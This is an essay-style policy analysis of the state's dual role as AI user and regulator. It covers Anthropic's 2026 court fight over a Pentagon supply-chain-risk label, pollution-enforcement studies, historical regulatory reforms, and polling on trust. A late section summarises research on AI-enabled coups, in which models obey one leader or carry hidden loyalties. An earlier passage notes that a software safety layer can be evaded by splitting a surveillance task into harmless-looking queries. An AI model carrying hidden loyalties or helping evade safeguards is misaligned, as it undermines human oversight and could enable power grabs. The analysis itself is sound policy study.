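On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, but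 based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had one win and one loss. Lin had ruled the 2010 designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors unlawful, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law.

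### What rival developers accepted

Much less is public about other developers' terms. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. His January order requires "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so developers that have signed since then have presumably accepted it, perhaps with other safeguards.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. He ran a competitor that had just lost the business, so his opinion is poor evidence of what the deal contained.

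A contractual limit like Anthropic's covers every forbidden use but relies on the customer's honesty. If the safety layer is software, it can block requests even from a dishonest customer, but only when it detects that they are forbidden. An analyst may get past it by splitting a surveillance task into a hundred harmless-looking questions. A developer worried about both problems would want both protections, but under Hegseth's order the contractual one is no longer available.

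Employees of rival AI developers were more willing to support Anthropic than the developers themselves were. The D.C. Circuit received 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic on 22 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. One came from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in their personal capacities. No rival developer filed a brief there in its own name, although four technology trade associations filed one jointly.

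### Did the Pentagon use a security power to get a better deal?

The threat of 24 February was plainly a bargaining move, because Hegseth offered to withhold the label if Anthropic accepted his terms. Even the D.C. Circuit, which later ruled for the Pentagon, said in its April order that a refusal by Anthropic was the "impetus" for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

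The government's later arguments make the threat harder to defend as a security measure. Its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the department's contractual rights. If so, the danger would have remained even if Amodei had signed, and Hegseth would have put a supplier he considered a possible saboteur on a military platform in return for a contract term.

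However, neither court found that the Pentagon had made the designation to improve its contract. Lin found that it punished Anthropic for its speech. She thought officials might well have made a quiet deal once they had punished Anthropic in public, but treated this as further evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit accepted the security finding. The claim that the Pentagon used the designation to get better contract terms is an inference from the ultimatum, Michael's two roles and his "very close" email.

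Anger, or a wish to frighten other suppliers, explains the breadth of the ban better than a desire for better terms on Claude does. A buyer seeking better terms had little to gain from making the housing finance regulator give up Claude. Anthropic also kept both limits despite the pressure.

The Pentagon could have taken a milder step, such as ending the contract or using the ordinary process for barring a contractor, which gives the company notice and a chance to reply. The legal blog Notice & Comment remarked in its *D.C. Circuit Review* that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down the relationship through normal procurement channels. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the government more often applies this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Choosing such an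 unusual tool calls for an explanation of why the usual ones would not do, though it does not prove a bad motive. Lin found no such explanation in the department's records.

### What other developers could conclude

A developer that refuses a customer's terms normally risks losing one contract. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company estimated its lost revenue for 2026 at "multiple billions", which means at least $2 billion, or 20 times the agreement's annual value. If a developer saw a 10% chance of a similar punishment, its expected loss from refusing would be at least $200 million, as much as the whole agreement's maximum value.

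That calculation probably exaggerates the future risk, because it assumed that all the measures were in force, including one the government no longer defends, the ban on contractors' other dealings. But a narrower label can still frighten customers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision had widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

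The two rulings protect a developer's public criticism better than its refusal to sign. Lin's ruling bars the government from punishing a company for speaking out, but the D.C. Circuit's allows the Pentagon to treat a supplier as a security risk after it declines a term, if officials can connect the refusal to doubts about the product. A cautious developer might accept the terms and say nothing. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work for major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

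The cautious approach could also affect safety testing. Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing that Claude's unpredictability helped justify the label, and every frontier model is unpredictable to some degree. A developer that tells government testers about strange behaviour in its model may worry that the Pentagon will use the report against it in a contract dispute. Nobody has shown that a developer has held back a finding for this reason.

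Anthropic's experience gives developers some reason to resist. It kept its limits and stayed in business, and the government kept seeking its help. In April, while the D.C. Circuit case was under way, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, which the NSA was reportedly using. Four days after the Pentagon won in court, Anthropic and other companies signed Trump's safety accord. A developer may be able to refuse the state's demands if the state badly wants its model, but a smaller supplier with an ordinary product has much less bargaining power.

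Congress could reduce the risk for all AI suppliers. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in July, next year's defence bill included a ban on designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, so a ban that covered only one would leave the Pentagon free to use the other.

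## What happened where the state regulated itself in other fields?

Nobody has yet measured whether governments enforce AI rules less strictly against themselves than against companies, because most of the rules are too new. Environmental law has a longer record. In the United States, the same pollution laws apply to city-owned and private power plants, so researchers can compare how often each type breaks them and how regulators respond.

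### Public and private facilities under the same laws

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares government-owned and privately owned facilities under two laws. The Clean Air Act sample covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The Safe Drinking Water Act sample covers 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of the utilities.

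They chose these facilities because a public hospital does much the same work as a private one. Their statistical models allowed for each facility's size or type, its earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
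| Serious breach of clean air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after a clean air breach | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in clean air violations are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke the rules in a given year, so a 9% higher rate at public facilities than at similar private ones means about 10 more violators per 1,000 facilities.

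The evidence of lenient enforcement is weaker, since only the result on fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro replied that their data cover almost every facility, so the other gaps are real too. Such data can show that the gaps existed in those years, but chance could still have caused them. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the clean air analysis to many other kinds of facility, the difference in violations also lost statistical significance.

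Their explanation is that politics changes the incentives to obey and enforce the law. A private utility can pass the price of a new filter on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade elected officials to raise the money. A firm caught breaking the law may lose customers and investors, while a public agency rarely has competitors. Agencies are also harder to punish than firms, because the regulator may depend on their services and they are more likely to win an appeal in court or in the legislature.

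In their theory, a regulator punishes a violation when the harm from tolerating it would outweigh the burden of punishing it. Suppose a leak does 10 units of harm, whoever causes it. If the regulator's burden is 8 units for punishing a firm and 12 for punishing an agency, it will punish the firm and tolerate the agency's leak. This can happen even if the regulator is honest and has no wish to protect the agency.

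The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of administrative and court battles over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants in the study, and the federal government owned only 15. The findings are therefore mainly about state and federal officials supervising towns, which have little say over a regulator's budget or staff. The Pentagon has far more influence in Washington than a town's water department, so the study may understate the problem within a national government, but its federal sample is too small to tell.

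### Researchers who found something different

*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, by Fu, Liu and Swallow, used more than 2 million records of drinking water violations from 1988 to 2017, including violations by tiny systems such as a motel's own supply. Public systems again had more health violations than private ones. But they had about 0.1 fewer failures to test or report per system each year, the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found.

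Some of the extra health violations at public systems may reflect more honest testing, because a private system that skips a test cannot discover that its water exceeds a limit. Fu and colleagues saw many records of private systems that missed a required sample and never submitted it.

System size explains part of the disagreement, because Konisky and Teodoro left out small utilities. In one of Fu and colleagues' models, large public systems had about 0.14 more testing and reporting failures a year than large private ones, as Konisky and Teodoro would predict. The gap almost vanished in a comparison of systems within the same municipality. In an earlier paper, Kosec and Wallsten concluded that without competition, ownership of a water system may "simply not matter much".

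The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found a different pattern of enforcement when they studied 2,515 large facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act in six states from 1997 to 2016. According to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, regulators took action against municipal sewage plants more often than against private facilities. Other government sites, such as hospitals and power plants, got less attention than private facilities but also committed fewer pollution violations.

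In one study, government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private ones showed no significant change. This is evidence against the view that punishing a public body is pointless because the public pays. The study covered legal and administrative penalties in general, so it does not show that fines in particular work.

### Four conflicts and four reforms

Pollution statistics are useful for studying thousands of routine decisions, but the evidence on rare disasters comes from individual cases. In two of the cases below, the government was promoting an industry or collecting revenue from it. In British military aviation and at US nuclear weapons sites, the government itself used the dangerous technology.

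| Case | Kind of conflict | Reform | Position of the new body | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Promotion | Split in two, 1974–75 | Independent commission | Yes |
| US Minerals Management Service | Revenue | Broken up from 2010 | Same department as before | Yes |
| British military aviation | Self-use | Single regulator, 2010 | Inside the defence ministry | Yes |
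| US nuclear weapons sites | Self-use | Outside safety board, 1988 | Independent agency | No |

Britain and the United States each regulated their own use without giving an outside body the power to compel the government. Britain gave real powers to a regulator inside the ministry, while the United States created an outside board that can only advise.

### Promotion: the Atomic Energy Commission

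From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage a new commercial nuclear power industry and keep it safe. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, many critics thought the commission favoured promotion and that its rules on reactor safety, plant location and environmental protection were inadequate.

The commission first tried to separate the two jobs internally. In 1961 it divided them between a general manager and a director of regulation, and in 1963 it moved them to different places. The criticism continued, and in 1973 the commission itself asked for the jobs to be separated by law. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a new research agency took over promotion. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to the official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025).

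The NRC (2014) credited the split on its blog with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", and it has published a history of the safety improvements it brought about at operating reactors. Both are the regulator's own accounts of its success. The split did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, four years after the NRC opened, though four years was hardly enough time for a new regulator to correct everything its predecessor had approved.

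The legal separation has lasted for half a century, but it may not protect the NRC's staff from pressure. In August 2025, Democrats on a House committee alleged that Energy Department officials had helped push out senior NRC staff. Their letter also cited reports that an official on loan from the department had told NRC leaders to expect to give blanket approval to reactor projects from the Energy and Defense departments, according to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). If these allegations by political opponents are true, the department that promotes nuclear power regained influence over its regulator without a change in the law.

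### Revenue: the Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, inspected offshore oil rigs and collected the government's income from them. The agency took part of that income as oil, which it sold. On 20 April 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous spill.

Honigsberg's *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that the agency had issued deepwater drilling permits that broke its own rules, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft regulations that suited them. The national commission on the spill concluded that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said revenue had consistently come before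 safety.

Graham also said that the regulators lacked expertise and that the industry had outmatched them. An inspector who doesn't understand a well can miss a danger even if the agency has no stake in royalties. Political pressure also mattered, since President George W. Bush had ordered agencies in 2001 to speed up energy projects.

After the disaster, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar replaced the agency with three bodies, all still in the Interior Department. One leases the seabed to oil companies, another inspects rigs and enforces the rules, and the third collects the money. William Reilly, the commission's other co-chairman, objected that keeping revenue and safety in one department still looked like a conflict of interest, according to Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts* (2010). He and Graham also complained that the leasing and safety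 divisions reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

The break-up removed the conflict from the inspectors' own agency but left it with their superiors. An interior secretary who wants more drilling can still choose the head of the safety bureau with that in mind.

### Self-use: British military aviation

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had bought the aircraft, flown it, and decided whether it was safe to fly.

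Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, describes how the ministry had come to put business and financial targets ahead of safety. The organisation that maintained the ministry's equipment had a "Strategic Goal" of cutting costs by 20% in five years. In 1998, eight years before the crash, an internal team warned of too few staff, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands.

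The ministry pursued savings it could measure, while a decline in safety might go unnoticed until an aircraft crashed. Biber's theory of agencies with several goals would predict this.

The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), according to Haddon-Cave's statement welcoming the reforms. On 1 April 2010 it opened the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which combined several regulators into one for all three armed services. The review had recommended that the regulator report to a senior civil servant, and the defence secretary agreed. The authority described itself as independent and autonomous, according to a report by the MAA External Audit Panel. It is independent of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, but it is still part of the defence ministry.

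*The Military Aviation Authority*, a self-published critique, complains that the authority's staff came mostly from the air force and consultants. Its author says the review confirmed his own evidence, and he is hostile to the officials involved, so his complaint is weak evidence that the authority was biased. But the trade-off between independence and expertise is real, because few people outside the air force know how to judge a military aircraft.

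Haddon-Cave had also recommended outside audits of the new regulator, and these took place in 2012 and 2014. The second examined how the authority had responded to the first, according to *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*. Such audits can show that an organisation has carried out its reforms, but showing that flying became safer would require comparing accident rates and allowing for changes in the aircraft and their missions.

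### Self-use: US nuclear weapons sites

The NRC took over regulating commercial reactors, but not the plants and laboratories that make US nuclear weapons. Those passed to the Energy Department, which both produces the weapons and regulates safety at its sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded this work from outside oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm.

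In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five seats and about 110 staff and oversees about 100 facilities. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains how Congress tried to make the board's advice influential. The board must publish its recommendations, the energy secretary must answer them in writing, and the Department of Energy must give the board prompt and unfettered access to sites and information. But the board cannot set rules or impose penalties.

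The board's reviewers have found dangers that the department missed in its own safety plans. The designers of a plutonium plant in South Carolina had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their senses and escape before receiving any radiation. The safety plan for transporting radioactive material at Los Alamos in New Mexico did not cover a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff. The board's inspectors also publish weekly reports on five sites, so outsiders learn about problems even when the work is secret.

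In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access in ways that GAO found inconsistent with the law. HSToday reported that the department replaced the order in June 2020. Access then improved, and in July 2025 the board's acting chairman, Summers (2025), reported no denials of access in the previous six months.

A year later the department had refused eight of the board's requests in six months, and some refusals ended access that the board's staff had long had. The refusals prevented a review of electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The board also lacked schedules of highly hazardous activities (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*), so its inspectors might not know which day to come.

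The board has also lost most of its members. It needs three to vote, but since October 2025 it has had only one, Patricia Lee, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Presidents nominate the members, and a 2019 law stops most of them from staying on after their terms end. A president can therefore weaken the board by not filling its seats.

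The department is trying to produce more weapons. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives for its laboratories and plants and cancelled four. It described this as a move from checking procedures to holding contractors accountable for results. In a letter, senators worried that the changes weakened safety protections and asked the department's inspector general to investigate (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

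In June 2026 a fire broke out at the Los Alamos plutonium plant in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the board called it the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and that officials said most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have. The fires show that publishing a danger does not ensure that the department will fix it. They are not a result of the department's restrictions on the board's access, because they began before those restrictions.

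### Did separation make anything safer?

None of the four cases provides a clean comparison of safety before and after the reform, partly because major accidents are so rare. If a disastrous oil well blowout has a one in 30 chance of happening each year, there is a 71% chance of ten years without one even if a reform does nothing. Technology, industry practice and public attention also change after a disaster, so a fall in accidents would not prove that the new regulator caused it.

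There is stronger evidence that separation changes what outsiders can learn. The weapons board put the department's refusals and the glove box fires on the public record, which the department would have had less reason to do. Earnhart and Jacobson's results also suggest that public facilities behave better after a regulator acts against them, although the study compared facilities, not more and less independent regulators.

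The weapons board also illustrates the drawbacks of separation. In 2018 outside reviewers found that feuding among its members had damaged morale and made others doubt that it could do its job. GAO later found that the board had carried out most of the reviewers' recommendations, but a small independent agency remains vulnerable to a few bad appointments. Such an agency also needs its own experts, who duplicate some of the department's, and it loses some independence if it borrows staff from the department to save money.

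### What carries over to AI

The cases are relevant to different parts of the state's dual role as user and regulator of AI. The pollution studies and the Nimrod inquiry are most relevant to public bodies that deploy AI, such as a benefits agency that checks its own fraud model. The Minerals Management Service is closer to a regulator of frontier AI companies, because it supervised private companies whose output the government wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission resembles a ministry that tests AI models while promoting the industry that makes them.

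Outside inspectors with security clearances have worked at nuclear weapons sites for decades, and much of what they write is public. Governments often give secrecy as a reason to keep outsiders away from military AI. The risk that published AI test results would help attackers may justify publishing less, but it does not explain withholding the results from cleared inspectors.

The small number of AI suppliers makes the older evidence harder to apply. An environmental regulator can punish one of several thousand power plants without affecting the national supply of electricity. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded its large frontier AI contracts to four companies, so a regulator that stopped one of them from supplying models would remove a quarter of those suppliers. Konisky and Teodoro's reasoning implies that the government would tolerate more from such a supplier, because punishing it would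 do the government more harm. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government may still punish a supplier it needs when they disagree about something else.

AI also changes much faster than a reactor or an aircraft. Lee (2026) complained in April that the Energy Department had supplied only one of five overdue items in four months. Reviewers can still examine a plutonium plant after a delay that long, but Executive Order 14409 limits early access to 30 days, which is too short to absorb one.

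Drinking water regulators can compare a sample with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit on how good a model may be at hacking. An AI regulator therefore has more room for judgment, and outsiders will find it harder to tell a lenient decision from a reasonable one.

Safety measures can also reduce a technology's usefulness to the state more in AI than they did in aviation. Better maintenance would have made the Nimrod safer and still useful to the air force, but a safeguard that stops a model from hacking also removes a capability that an intelligence agency may want.

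## Do the dual role and the exemptions make frontier oversight less credible?

Konisky and Teodoro found that US regulators were less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones. Someone who knows this has a reason to put less faith in a public plant's clean record, and could have a similar doubt about a government's verdict on an AI model it wants to use. Oversight is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe in it. What they need to believe depends on who they are:

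- **The public** needs to believe that a model is reasonably safe if the government's testers let it through.
- **Developers** need to believe that the government will judge their models by risk, and will not use what they disclose against them in a contract dispute.
- **Other states** need to believe that a government restrains its own frontier AI, including its military AI, as well as its companies.

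Surveys measure only whether people trust a regulator. This is indirect evidence of its credibility, because people can trust a biased regulator or distrust a fair one.

### How a conflict weakens an approval

Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit 1,000 models to a regulator and 80% are safe. A neutral regulator passes 95% of the safe models and, by mistake, 10% of the unsafe ones. A regulator whose government wants to use the models also passes 95% of the safe models, but it passes 40% of the unsafe ones.

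| | Neutral regulator | Regulator with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models approved, out of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe models approved, out of 200 | 20 | 80 |
| All models approved | 780 | 840 |
| Chance that an approved model is unsafe | 20 ÷ 780 = 2.6% | 80 ÷ 840 = 9.5% |

The conflict makes an approved model almost four times as likely to be unsafe. Approval is still informative, because an untested model has a higher risk of being unsafe, at 20%. It would become uninformative only if the regulator approved unsafe models at the same rate as safe ones.

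Even a neutral regulator can lose credibility, because outsiders do not know how many unsafe models it approves. If they think the regulator is equally likely to be neutral or to have a conflict of interest, they should expect 50 unsafe models among 810 approvals, or 6.2%. If the regulator is neutral, that estimate is more than double the true risk. Declaring itself fair would not help, since a biased regulator would do the same. It could publish its test results, but the US testing centre mostly stopped doing that in June 2026.

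Developers and their customers also care about safe models that the regulator blocks. The neutral regulator blocks 40 safe models and 180 unsafe ones, so 18% of the models it blocks are safe. If a government used its powers to punish suppliers and blocked 30% of safe models, 240 of the 420 models it blocked would be safe, or 57%, and a block would be poor evidence that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's customers faced this problem in 2026, when two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had good security grounds for designating the company a supply chain risk.

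Outsiders have less information under the real American system than in the example, because the testers do not issue approvals. When a company releases a model, the public cannot tell whether the testers found nothing wrong or found a danger and were ignored.

### Do people trust governments to regulate AI?

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The level of trust that polls report depends on how and when they are conducted. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, while Stanford University's AI Index put the figure at 31%, according to the news site dev.ua.

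The dual role may have little to do with this distrust. In the 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become the more sceptical party since 2024, a period in which the White House changed hands. The government's stake in AI is the same whichever party a voter supports, so it cannot explain the gap. Party loyalty does not explain all of the distrust either, since Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39% of American adults in September 2026 thought neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI.

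Exposed misconduct does not necessarily destroy trust. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI. In the Netherlands and Australia, about two-thirds or more did, despite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt. People there may have given the state credit for the inquiries that followed, or may never have connected the scandals with AI regulation.

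The figure was highest in India, at 89%, although Indian law lets the central government exempt any state body from the data protection act. High trust is therefore poor evidence that a country's exemptions are narrow or its regulators are independent.

Two British polls asked about parts of the conflict. On the state as a promoter of industry, *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reported that 84% of 1,928 adults were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. It is an opinion piece by Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours stricter AI rules. On the state as a user of AI, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reported that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Neither figure measures whether people doubt a government's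 judgment of commercial models because it uses such models itself.

Americans seem to want regulators who are independent of both government and industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33% and AI companies with 21%. The gap between the experts and the agency is only weak evidence of this preference, because people could choose both and a new agency might have no stake in using AI.

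Americans still want AI rules despite their distrust of the government. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

Researchers disagree about whether trust in government affects support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey, found that people who trusted the government more were more in favour of regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found no such link among 14,239 people in seven countries. The earlier study asked about slowing or banning advanced AI, and the later one asked whether AI requires regulation at all, which may explain the difference. If Lundgren and Tallberg are right, voters could still want a government to regulate AI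 even if it lost credibility as a regulator.

### Dangers that cross the boundary of an exemption

A law can exempt a military model, but the exemption does not limit the damage if the model escapes or someone steals it. A leaked hacking tool caused this kind of damage before frontier AI existed. The NSA is widely believed to have developed EternalBlue, a spying tool that exploited a Microsoft Windows flaw found in ordinary civilian computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. The next month, criminals or state hackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments.

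A frontier model could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because it can find new flaws as well as exploit a known one. The worst case would be if someone stole a model whose safeguards a defence contractor had removed. The EU AI Act does not require anyone to test such a model.

Defence ministries can test their own systems and have strong reasons to guard them, but outsiders cannot check how well they do either. A regulator's assurance about frontier risk therefore covers only part of the risk, and the public cannot tell how large the rest is.

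### What other states make of military exemptions

Suppose two rival states each promise to test frontier models before release but exempt their armed forces. Each mainly fears the other's military models, which neither promise covers, so each still has a reason to build its own quickly. On this argument, other states will discount an AI law that exempts military use.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial test. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined and built its own bomb. But nearly every other country joined, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not arm. States that gain enough from a rule can evidently accept it even if it spares the most powerful militaries. The comparison with AI is loose, because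 the nuclear treaty restrains most of the world's armies, whereas the exemptions in AI laws typically spare the army of every country that adopts them.

The public in other countries does not seem to hold the EU's military exclusion against it. Pew Research Center found that a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This trust partly reflects people's general opinion of the EU. In Poland, 61% of people who viewed the EU favourably trusted it on AI, against 17% of those who did not. Few respondents are likely to have known about the exclusion, which is in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, and a defence ministry would read it much more closely.

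Lundgren and Tallberg offer better evidence of what people want from military rules. They showed respondents pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People preferred government to company control in policing and warfare. Their preference for international rules was clearest in warfare, which the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both leave out.

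However, people in the two countries with the most advanced AI were less keen on international rules. Across all the uses in the study, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. An American or Chinese government that exempted its armed forces from an international agreement might therefore lose little political support at home.

### Do people comply more with rules that bind the rule-maker?

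A developer would plausibly cooperate more willingly with a government that follows its own rules, but Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not test this. Although they wrote that regulation in line with public preferences is more likely to command compliance, they measured preferences rather than compliance, and their proposals did not vary in whether the rules applied to the state.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, is the best-known historical study of a government that accepted limits on itself. It examines public debt in England after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained more control over the Crown's finances. North and Weingast argued that lenders became willing to lend the government far more because it could no longer easily break its promises. Later historians have disputed how quickly borrowing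 became cheaper, and wars and new financial institutions also changed the market.

An American AI developer is in some ways like one of those lenders. Its participation in government testing is voluntary, so it can hold back if it fears officials will misuse what it shares. Enforceable limits on how agencies may use test access could lead it to share more. But a lender who refused the Crown usually lost only the interest, while Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms put much of its other business at risk. Developers may take part because they are afraid to refuse, so a long list of signed testing agreements does not prove they find the testers credible.

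### Could unchecked state use concentrate power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Anyone who attempts a coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and some of them may refuse. Their refusal matters less if AI systems can do their work. A leader might openly deploy systems that obey only him, or somebody might build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public. A small group might also gain exclusive access to models that are much better than anyone else's at hacking or planning.

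Exemptions make these dangers harder to detect. AI laws usually exclude military systems, so the ordinary regulator would have no right to check whether one obeyed a single person or had a hidden loyalty. A regulator who answered to that person would also have little reason to check.

The argument depends on forecasts about what AI will be able to do, and nobody has carried out a coup in this way. The evidence from existing systems concerns much smaller abuses. For example, Public Citizen, an advocacy group, repeated an allegation that Elon Musk's DOGE team used AI to monitor at least one federal agency's communications for hostility to President Trump. If the allegation is true, officials have used AI to look for disloyalty among the people who might refuse an order.

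*Regulating Government AI and the Challenge of Sociotechnical Design* argues that government AI is most concerning in areas where officials have wide discretion and the law has long tolerated weak accountability. This is a reason to worry even if nobody is planning a coup. Intelligence and border control are plausible examples, and many of the exemptions apply to both. Software can apply to everybody the same discretion that a human analyst has time to apply in only a few cases.

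Ending the exemptions would not be enough to remove the danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that the US Congress has limited ability to regulate government AI in advance, because developing and deploying it involves many separate choices. Barring the state from using AI altogether would not help either. Davidson and colleagues also feared that the head of an AI company might seize power, and a government without capable AI of its own would be badly placed to stop such a takeover.

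### Does using AI make a better regulator?

Sharkey expects companies to have more confidence in a government that uses AI itself, and also described how agencies learn where the market is failing. As buyers, they find out how little a supplier discloses and how hard it is to switch to another.

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, went further and proposed that governments or other public bodies fund and provide AI models themselves. They argued that building AI gives public bodies "experience that does not arrive from hands-off regulation". They meant models that the public could use and researchers could study, which would involve much less secrecy than an intelligence agency's use of a commercial model.

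Advocates of faster adoption add that a state that does not use AI will soon be unable to oversee it. Companies' AI agents already do work in hours that would take a person days, and inspectors without similar tools could not keep up. A government with no staff experienced with AI would also have to rely on what suppliers told it. If it put off adoption until a crisis, it might rush systems into use with few checks.

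A regulator with a conflict of interest can still protect the public better than an independent one if experience using AI makes it better at detecting unsafe models. In the earlier example, suppose an independent regulator that has never used AI misses 30% of the unsafe models. It approves 60 of them along with 760 safe ones, so 7.3% of its approvals are unsafe. A regulator that uses AI misses only 10% but knowingly approves another 10% because the state wants them. It approves 40 unsafe models, which make up 5% of its approvals.

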